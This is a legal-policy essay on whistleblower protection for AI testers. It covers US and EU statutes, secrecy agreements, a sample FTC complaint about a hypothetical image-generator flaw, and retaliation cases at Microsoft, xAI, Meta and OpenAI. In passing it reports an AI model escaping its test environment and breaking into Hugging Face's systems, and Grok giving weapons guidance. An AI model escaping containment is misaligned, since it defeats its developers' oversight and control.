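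The strongest part of the letter is its record of warnings. Experts, including some at Microsoft, had called RC4 dangerous for more than a decade. Wyden's staff urged senior Microsoft officials on 29 July 2024 to warn customers. On 11 October Microsoft published a blog post with advice and announced that it was working on an update to disable RC4. Eleven months later it had not released the update. The FTC's staff could see from these dates how long Microsoft had had to act, even if they knew nothing about encryption.

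Wyden's facts cover each part of the legal test for unfairness, though he did not go through it point by point. The theft of millions of patients' records is a substantial injury. Customers could in theory have avoided it by changing the settings, but most never do, and he complained that Microsoft had put its warning in a technical post on an obscure page on a Friday afternoon. Windows already supported a much better encryption method, so keeping the old one on by default had little obvious benefit.

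Microsoft disputed the last point. It told reporters that RC4 made up less than 0.1% of its traffic, and that disabling it all at once would break many customers' systems. The FTC would have to weigh avoiding that disruption as a benefit to consumers. In December 2025 Microsoft announced that it would turn RC4 off by default by mid-2026. Wyden's letter may have hastened the change, but Microsoft had promised it before he wrote.

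An employee should not copy everything in the letter. Wyden compared Microsoft to "an arsonist selling firefighting services", accused it of having a near-monopoly and brought in several unrelated security failures. A senator can write that way to attract attention, but the same language from an employee would make it easy for the company to portray the complaint as a grudge, and the extra accusations would give the FTC's staff more to check before they reached the main one.

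For Flaw A, the main text of a complaint to the FTC might be:

> The company advertises its image generator as suitable for all ages. On 9 November 2026 I entered the prompt "A nurse on a night shift" 100 times, using a free account and the default settings. Six of the pictures were sexualised. The full log is attached. Neither the advertising nor the product warns parents that this can happen. I reported the results to the product safety team on 10 November and later to the board. The company has not fixed the generator, added a warning or changed the advertising. I believe the all-ages claim is likely to mislead parents about something that would affect whether they let a child use the product. I ask the FTC to investigate the claim and to obtain the company's own tests of the generator since launch.

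The complaint covers each element of deception, and anyone at the agency can repeat the test in a morning. Jones's letter to the FTC also compared Microsoft's advertising with what its product did, but it gave no failure rate. The complaint asks for something the FTC has the power to do. It describes the company's tests only as a category, so the agency can make its demand without revealing which of them the tester has seen.

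The sample complaint is written for a tester who is willing to sign it. An anonymous version would have to leave out the dates of the internal reports, because the company could match them to the ticket in a few minutes, but those dates are the best evidence that the company knew about the flaw. The tester could instead give the dates to a lawyer, who can tell the FTC that the evidence exists and agree with the agency on how to handle it before turning it over.

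## What the law protects

Most US whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but an AI model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. For example, no statute sets a maximum failure rate for a chatbot that talks to distressed teenagers. If a company fires a tester for reporting that its chatbot fails these teenagers too often, its lawyers can argue that the tester had no protection because nothing in the report was illegal.

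The best-known statement of this gap in legal protection is "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 open letter from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wrote that ordinary protections were insufficient because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated" (quoted by the Institute for Law and AI). They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

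In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss a more recent example, in which a model escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned a government agency beforehand that a model might escape, because private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing.

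The gap is narrower than the letter suggests, because a flaw often makes a company's claims about its product false. No US law forbids an image generator from sexualising a nurse, but a tester who reports that the generator is deceptively advertised as suitable for all ages is reporting a suspected breach of law.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. It protects employees of publicly traded companies and of their subsidiaries and contractors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that an AI company's staff may qualify if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of an SEC rule. The act also covers reports of mail, wire and bank fraud. Employees can report to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague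 with authority to investigate. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026.

The burden of proof favours the employee, who has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, meaning it played some part. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the employee need not prove the employer meant to retaliate. If a company dismisses a tester in a reorganisation six weeks after a report, its best defence is a document written before the report that shows the job was already due to be cut.

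An employee who wins their case can get their job back, along with back pay, interest, compensation for other losses and legal costs. They must first file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, and it is easy to miss that deadline while negotiating with the company.

Small differences in a law's wording decide many whistleblower cases. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress closed that gap in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that contractors' employees were covered too.

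The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 pays whistleblowers more, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty, lost his job after telling senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not told the SEC. The SEC's current rules require a written report to the agency before the retaliation happens.

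Someone who meets that condition can go straight to federal court and claim double back pay, even if the employer is not a listed company. But Dodd-Frank does not expressly state Sarbanes-Oxley's lighter burden of proof, so a court may require stronger evidence that the report caused the dismissal. A tester who finds Flaw B, the false assurance to parents and investors about a chatbot safeguard, should have a lawyer send the SEC a report no later than the day the board gets its letter.

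### California's general law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 is the most useful law for many testers in the state, because it covers suspected breaches of any federal, state or local law, including advertising rules. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe a law has been broken and report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. An employer also may not punish someone because it thinks they might report later.

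The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. Without that rule, a company could argue that a red-teamer who reported a flaw was only doing their job and so was not protected.

The employee's burden of proof is the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley, but a 2023 law, SB 497, lightens it if the employer punishes them within 90 days of a protected report. The court then presumes retaliation unless the employer offers evidence of another reason. An employee who wins can recover lost wages and legal fees, and the court can add a penalty of up to $10,000.

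### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *SB 53* also protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to warn the authorities, or a responsible person at the company, of a catastrophic danger, even if the danger breaks no law. The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5. Under SB 53, an employee can ask a court to order a stop to the retaliation while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

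The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold for the act's heavier duties. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that some current models fall below the act's computing threshold but that many may pass it as the technology advances. The Institute for Law and AI points out that the act governs only employment contracts under California law, so it may not protect a tester in a California developer's London office.

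The danger must also come from one of a few causes, including help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. FindLaw's copy of the Labor Code lists some exceptions, including one for information that is already public in much the same form. A company might therefore defend Flaw C, its missing biological weapons monitor, by saying that its model only repeats textbooks. The tester can avoid that argument by reporting the breach of the company's published framework, which any employee may do.

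The harm threshold excludes most of what red-teamers find. A chatbot that harmed 200 teenagers one at a time would not meet it, because the deaths or injuries have to come from a single incident.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The word "illusion" is partly fair, because people may hear that California protects AI whistleblowers and assume that includes them. An employee outside the safety team who warns of a lawful but catastrophic danger could lose their job and then find that the act never covered them.

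Supporters of a narrow law can argue that if the law protected every employee who thought a product dangerous, a company might have to defend many ordinary dismissals in court and prove its reasons to a high standard. Officials would also have to separate serious warnings from disagreements over product design. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader safety bill that would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers, so he might have vetoed a wider SB 53 too. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the act's general approach as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to rules that may not work, and calls it a critical first step.

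The cost argument is stronger against licensing or mandatory testing than against whistleblower protection, since a company that does not punish its staff has little to pay. "Illusion" is too strong a word for a law that protects the tester in Flaw C well. But the act adds no protection for the testers in Flaws A and B, and most people who test consumer products will have to rely on section 1102.5.

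### Laws that already protect warnings of danger

New York has had a broader rule since 2022. Its Labor Law section 740 protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report a suspected breach of law or what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. A court can order reinstatement, back pay and, for malicious retaliation, punitive damages. A New York tester could therefore report Flaw B as a danger to teenagers' health without proving that anyone committed fraud.

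Another federal law, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, may help in other cases. It protects employees of federal contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several of the largest AI developers sell to the US government. The law's wording does not require the danger to relate to the government contract, although a company would probably argue that it should. Employees can report to Congress, an inspector general, a law enforcement agency or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. They must again first show that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, and the remedies include reinstatement and back pay. Debates about AI rarely mention the statute, so a tester may want to ask a lawyer about it by number.

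The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which has explicitly covered the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, if they had reasonable grounds to think their information was true. It also covers reports of conduct that is not strictly illegal but defeats the purpose of EU rules. Workers normally have to give the company or an authority time to respond before going public, but not if the public is in imminent danger.

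Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, once a worker shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The worker's initial burden is lighter than in the United States, where the employee must first link the harm to the report. Each EU country sets its own remedies, but these must include compensation and a way to stop the retaliation during a case. The directive also protects workers from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

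An American can report to the EU AI Office, but doing so is unlikely to protect them much if a California company fires them in California. The protection comes from the national laws of EU countries and mainly benefits people who work there.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the economy. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act.

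The bill would protect reports of any breach of federal law connected with AI, and of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which here means only a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A report about a jailbreak or a chatbot that leaks prescriptions would have to qualify under another category.

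The bill's most disputed words are "failure to appropriately respond", which Gitau and colleagues say appear in no other federal whistleblower law. An employee would apparently have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. The company could then cite any response, however cosmetic, as proof that the report was never protected. If Microsoft had dismissed Shane Jones after blocking a few of his prompts, its lawyers could have called those blocks an appropriate response.

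This part of the bill might also leave the first internal report of a flaw unprotected, because a company cannot have failed to respond to a danger it has not heard about. The bill's protection for reasonable beliefs would reduce this problem but not remove it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees has done for decades. That would be a better rule because it would not encourage companies to make token repairs. If the phrase stays, the tester's record of dates, replies and retests becomes legal as well as technical evidence.

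Another definition could leave some testers of consumer products unprotected. The bill's definition of an artificial system excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. A company might argue that this exclusion covers an image generator inside an office suite. The tester could reply that the bill's definition of AI also includes machine-learning techniques themselves, and that the exclusion doesn't apply to those.

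According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The burden of proof would be the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs. The company could not use a contract to take these rights away or force the dispute into arbitration.

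For a first complaint to the Labor Department, the bill uses the procedure of an aviation safety law, which gives workers only 90 days to file. The limit of at least three years that the centre describes applies to lawsuits. Unless Congress clarifies the deadline, a dismissed tester should assume it is 90 days.

Gitau and colleagues propose many other changes. Four matter especially to red-teamers:

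- They would cover outside evaluators who test a model under a written agreement. These evaluators often have no employment or paid contract with the developer, so the present bill would probably leave them out.
- They would protect reports of breaches of state AI law. At present a tester could not rely on a breach of SB 53 and would have to present Flaw C as a danger.
- They would treat an employer's withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation, and let the worker stay in the country while a complaint is pending.
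- They would name equity, meaning shares and similar rights, in the rules on back pay. Self-reported figures put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the salary, double back pay for a year would merely replace what the engineer had lost.

They also want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison sentences for individuals who knowingly retaliate. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation. A fine that large would deter retaliation far better than one employee's back pay, but it would also give companies much more reason to fight the bill. The protections for evaluators and visa holders would cost less and seem more urgent.

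The bill has made little formal progress. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, shows no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and lists only one of that committee's 23 members among the sponsors. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. As of early December 2026, the proposal was not a law that testers could rely on.

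### Whether Congress might override state protection

Some federal proposals would pre-empt, or replace, state law. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June, combined whistleblower protections with federal rules for frontier models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), its wording could have displaced the frontier AI laws of several states. But the draft's definition of catastrophic risk would have been broader than SB 53's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it did not require a single incident, so harm spread over many cases might have counted.

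A later proposal, the original FRONTIER Act, seemed worse for whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace the FRONTIER Act* reports that it would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including parts of SB 53, and criticises its treatment of whistleblowers compared with the earlier draft. Even if SB 53's ban on retaliation had survived, it could have lost most of its value for the tester in Flaw C. That tester is safest when reporting that a developer broke its own framework, which would no longer be a breach if Congress removed the state requirement to follow it.

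The danger that federal law would pre-empt stronger state laws had receded by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that none of the three leading frontier AI bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would do so. Representative Sara Jacobs describes one of the three, the SAFE AI Act, as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). State law can change too. California's governor had until 30 September to sign the latest batch of AI and privacy bills (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Anyone about to report should therefore have a lawyer check the current Labor Code.

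### Secrecy agreements

A non-disclosure agreement is a promise to keep information secret, and a non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company. Either can silence a tester who has a legal right to speak, because few people know which parts of a contract a court would refuse to enforce.

When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the Right to Warn signatories, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down without a court order after journalists reported the practice. A departing employee with a less newsworthy case might have had to choose between the money and the right to criticise the company.

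SEC Rule 21F-17 is the clearest federal rule on such contracts. It forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the contract stopped anyone from reporting. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

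In 2024 whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, alleging that OpenAI's agreements broke these rules. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the whistleblowers said the agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required the company's approval before staff disclosed information to federal authorities, and made staff give up whistleblower awards. The approval requirement, if it existed, was the most serious of these terms, because employees would have had to alert the company before reporting it to the regulator. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements. No SEC penalty over them is publicly known.

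Rule 21F-17 helps with Flaw B but not with a report to the FTC about Flaw A. SB 53 fills part of that gap by banning contracts that block protected reports. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* lists the ban among the act's broader features. Other testers have to hope that a court would refuse to enforce a secrecy agreement against a report to a regulator, as the judge in Charles Erhart's case largely did. They might need to go through a lawsuit to find out.

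The federal bill would stop employers from using a contract to waive an employee's rights. Gitau and colleagues want it to also forbid employers from imposing such a contract, as Rule 21F-17 does. This would help employees who never consult a lawyer and assume that what they signed is binding.

### The three flaws under each law

The table covers testers who work where the law applies, have reasonable grounds for the report and send it to a recipient the law recognises. Courts have decided few cases about AI flaws, so several answers are estimates.

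| Law | Flaw A: sexualised pictures from an "all ages" generator | Flaw B: false assurance about a safeguard for teenagers | Flaw C: missing biological weapons monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Unlikely | Yes, if the company is publicly traded | Only if the company also misled investors |
| Dodd-Frank | Unlikely | Yes, after a written report to the SEC | Only if the company also misled investors and the tester told the SEC |
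| California section 1102.5 | Probably, as false advertising | Yes, as fraud or false advertising | Yes, as a breach of SB 53 |
| SB 53 | No | No | Yes |
| New York section 740 | Probably, as false advertising | Yes, as a danger to health or as fraud | Yes, as a danger to public safety |
| Federal contractor law | Unlikely | Possibly, as a danger to health | Probably, as a danger to public safety |
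| EU directive | Probably, under consumer law | Probably, under consumer or financial law | Probably, under the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Probably, as a breach of the FTC Act | Yes, as fraud or an unaddressed danger | Probably, as an unaddressed danger |

For Flaw A, legal protection may depend on whether the tester's report identifies a suspected violation of law. A tester who writes only that the pictures are offensive has described a bad product. The tester could add, "I believe the all-ages claim breaks section 5 of the FTC Act and California's false advertising law." This would also put the company on notice that the law may protect the tester. The tester does not have to be right about the violation, but needs a sensible reason to believe in it. It is best to include the sentence in the first internal report, because a lawyer who adds the legal theory after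 the dismissal will have a harder time showing that the tester believed it at the time.

### A tester in Jones's position

Jones worked for a company based in Washington State, which in 2024 had no general statute protecting private-sector whistleblowers. But the state's courts let a dismissed employee sue if the dismissal violates a clear public policy, and retaliation for reporting an employer's misconduct can qualify. In the 1989 case *Dicomes v. State*, the state's supreme court said judges should weigh how serious the alleged wrongdoing was and whether the employee reported it in a reasonable way.

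By that standard, Jones's letter to the FTC in March 2024 was his safest step outside the company. He had tried internal channels for three months, and he was reporting an age rating he believed was misleading. Federal and state law both forbid deceptive marketing, and the FTC is the regulator responsible for it. His open letter of December 2023 would have been much harder to defend. He had waited only five days for OpenAI's answer, posted the letter publicly on LinkedIn and identified no law that either company had broken.

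Even a strong claim would have protected Jones only if Microsoft had dismissed him. In 1997 the same court refused to extend this kind of lawsuit to a transferred employee. If Microsoft had moved Jones to worse work or left him out of meetings, he might have had no remedy under this rule.

Federal law gave him little more protection. Microsoft is publicly traded, so Sarbanes-Oxley covered him as an employee, but his letters concerned consumers and children, not investors. He could have strengthened his position by identifying a specific statement to shareholders about AI safety that his evidence contradicted, if there was one. To be protected under Dodd-Frank, he would have had to report to the SEC, but he wrote to the FTC. The federal contractor law might have applied to Microsoft, but he would have had to persuade a court that sexualised and violent pictures were a substantial danger to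 public health or safety.

Working in California would have protected him more than anything else available at the time. Section 1102.5 would have covered a report of deceptive marketing to the FTC or to a manager able to correct it, and it forbids demotion and other punishments as well as dismissal. SB 53 would not have helped even if it had been in force, because odd images do not pose a catastrophic risk.

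Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, his FTC letter would probably have qualified as a protected report of a suspected breach of federal law, and members of Congress would have been proper recipients of his letters to them. Protection for his February post to colleagues is less certain, because the bill covers reports to supervisors and people with authority to act, and many of the post's 70,000 views must have come from people who were neither. The bill would not cover the LinkedIn letter. Gitau and colleagues would protect publication after internal or official reports had failed, or where the danger was imminent and serious, but five days of silence from OpenAI would be a weak basis for claiming either.

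## Retaliation in practice

Shane Jones kept his job after taking his concerns above his managers. Several people who raised safety concerns at OpenAI, xAI and Meta have since lost their jobs. OpenAI and Meta gave reasons unrelated to safety, and no court is known to have ruled that any of the dismissals was retaliation.

### How common retaliation is

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed.

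Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have, or between 57% and 67%. The percentages are ranges because the sources left some cases unclear. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%.

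Half of the 30 made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it. Only four (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

These figures may mislead because every case was famous and successful. The lists probably leave out many people who suffered no retaliation, because a tester whose manager thanks them and fixes the fault rarely makes the news. This makes retaliation look more common than it is. The lists also leave out people who gave up after their employer punished them, which makes it look rarer. Nobody knows which omission has the larger effect. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, so Beri and Baker think the 13% figure is probably too low for whistleblowers in general. The mix of employers also differs from the AI industry's, since government bodies made up 43% of the sample and a fifth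 of the cases came from intelligence work.

Thirty cases would be too few for a precise estimate even if they were a fair sample of all whistleblowers. The Wilson method used earlier for the image generator gives an interval of 39% to 73% for 17 out of 30, and 49% to 81% for 20 out of 30. The study is good evidence that retaliation is common in cases that become well known, but it does not show that an employee who files a ticket about an odd image has a 60% chance of facing retaliation.

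### The 90% claim

AIWI's statistic that over 90% of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally is credited to the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and others. The figure remains unverified, and Beri and Baker's data do not support it. In their sample of 30 famous cases, 15 people first reported internally and at least 17 suffered retaliation, so at most 15 of those 17, or 88%, first reported internally. The true share is probably lower, because this assumes that every internal reporter suffered retaliation. But a small sample of famous cases cannot refute a claim about retaliation cases in general.

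Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous. Suppose 900 employees report a problem to their managers and 100 go to a regulator, and employers punish one in five of each group. Then 180 of the 200 victims, or 90 per cent, reported internally, although both groups ran the same risk. A fair comparison would need to count the people in each group who escaped punishment, and few of them leave any public trace.

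A better argument for reporting confidentially to a regulator is that an employer can't deliberately punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. That advantage ends if the employer finds out about the report.

### Devin Kim and xAI

Of the recent disputes, Devin Kim's most closely resembles the case of a tester who finds a flaw that goes unaddressed. Kim joined xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and by December he was leading its work on research tools. His allegations appear in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed in a California court on 9 June.

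Kim says he warned in January 2025 that Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs and biological weapons. In July he proposed testing the model more strictly for biological risks and training it to refuse dangerous questions. He also studied Grok's political and racial bias, and told his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, that the model favoured some racial groups over others. On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

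The complaint quotes Ba as saying "AI safety is useless". Ba dismissed Kim on 15 September 2025, in the week Kim planned to present his safety work to the company's leaders. Kim says Ba made a series of false accusations at the meeting and then took them back.

xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No ruling in the case is publicly known, so almost everything public about it comes from one side.

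If Kim can prove that Ba withdrew his accusations, that will be strong evidence of pretext, because an employer with a genuine reason seldom abandons it in the same conversation. Kim's July warnings also came less than 90 days before the dismissal, and California law presumes retaliation within that period if the warnings were protected.

xAI can argue that Kim's warnings were not legally protected, because he reported only to people inside the company and the complaint describes much of what he said as advocacy for more resources and better safeguards. The complaint also says he understood that Grok's answers could break weapons laws and others, but the court will want to know whether he told anyone so at the time. If he named a law in an email from July 2025, that would help him more than general warnings.

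The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced Kim as its new president the week before he sued.

### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, reported specific flaws and went to a regulator. *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security* (2025), on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, summarises his allegations. He said hackers were taking over roughly 100,000 accounts a day in 2022, and by 2024 as many as 400,000 users a day were getting locked out. He also said WhatsApp lacked standard protections against scraping, the automated copying of users' data. In his view, the failure to fix these problems violated Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC.

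Meta dismissed a WhatsApp security executive in February 2025, citing "poor performance". The dismissal came less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg that he had tipped off the SEC, and a month after he told Meta that he had filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025).

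Baig sued that September under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case because he had not alleged enough facts to show that he had reported securities fraud, wire fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls, another subject the act covers. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he could file a revised complaint.

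His suit failed because he sued under a law that did not cover the kind of wrongdoing he had warned about. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes his warnings as concerning possible violations of an FTC order, which a company can break without deceiving its investors. Reporting the problem to the SEC did not make it a securities violation. The ruling did not settle whether WhatsApp was insecure or why Meta dismissed him.

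### The two Meta researchers

Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge lost their jobs at Meta after giving Congress anonymous statements about child safety. They had reported the suppression of research into dangers to children, which is more a practice than a single product flaw, and they went to Congress rather than a regulator. On 22 July 2026, Senator Grassley wrote to Zuckerberg and three other Meta executives about the dismissals and asked for answers by 5 August. He made no finding against the company, but complained that Meta had never fully answered an April 2025 letter about another whistleblower, Sarah Wynn-Williams.

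According to the researchers' lawyers, DeFriez posted on Meta's internal network *The Washington Post*'s article about the disclosures in September 2025, and the human resources department deleted it. When he objected, his manager told him that the department had apparently been monitoring him for seven months because he had complained about internal censorship. The news aggravated a chronic illness, and he went on medical leave. When he returned in January 2026, his manager told him to do no more work, and on 13 January Meta gave him notice. The lawyers say Meta dismissed Sevedge on 20 May, the day Sevedge was due to travel for a research project, without telling his supervisor.

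Meta attributed the dismissals to a reorganisation. The men's lawyers reply that each was the only person on his team to lose his job and that both had excellent reviews. Cutting only one person from a team invites suspicion, though companies sometimes have reason to cut a single post.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that she had opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised child-safety concerns and was dismissed within weeks of objecting. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

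She objected to a product that OpenAI had not yet launched, and executives often have disagreements of this kind. Her dispute did not involve a tested flaw or, as far as is known, a regulator. No lawsuit over her dismissal is publicly known.

Sayidali and colleagues say almost nobody could prove that the dismissal was retaliation. An outsider would find it just as hard to rule out OpenAI's explanation. If a colleague made a credible complaint of discrimination, the company had to deal with it whatever the dismissed employee thought of adult mode. The most useful evidence would be the date of that complaint and whether anyone who disliked her objections had encouraged it.

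### Korbak, Wang and Balesni at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

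Each of them describes a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the three say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

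Wang says that OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never did. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by three people who help AI whistleblowers, adds that she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

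On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about the new Astra model to *The Information* and said that their abrupt dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI would use the affair to end METR's work or restrict its access. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not describe them. No lawsuit is publicly known.

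None of the three says that OpenAI dismissed them for reporting a particular flaw, and none is known to have gone to a regulator, so a legal claim would be difficult even if their account is right. California's general whistleblower law does not cover reports to METR, so OpenAI could have treated Korbak badly for being frank with an evaluator it had invited in without breaking any whistleblower law.

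The company might also be right about one of the three and wrong about another. Opening an executive's email is a more concrete breach than talking too much to evaluators, although employees would not normally lose their jobs for doing so by accident and promptly reporting it. OpenAI has made each case harder for outsiders to judge by describing all three as one pattern.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

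A dismissal can have several causes, and the employer holds most of the evidence about them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his 2024 dismissal from OpenAI is an unusually clear example. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the main official reason was a leak: he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. But he says the company also told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was a security memo he had written. If so, he might have kept his job had he done only one of these things.

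Few managers say aloud that they are punishing an employee for a report. Some laws address this problem by requiring the employee to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, but the employee still needs some evidence of what the managers were thinking. The employer's lawyers will also look for a grudge, though having one does not make a report false. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have a grudge, usually alongside moral reasons.

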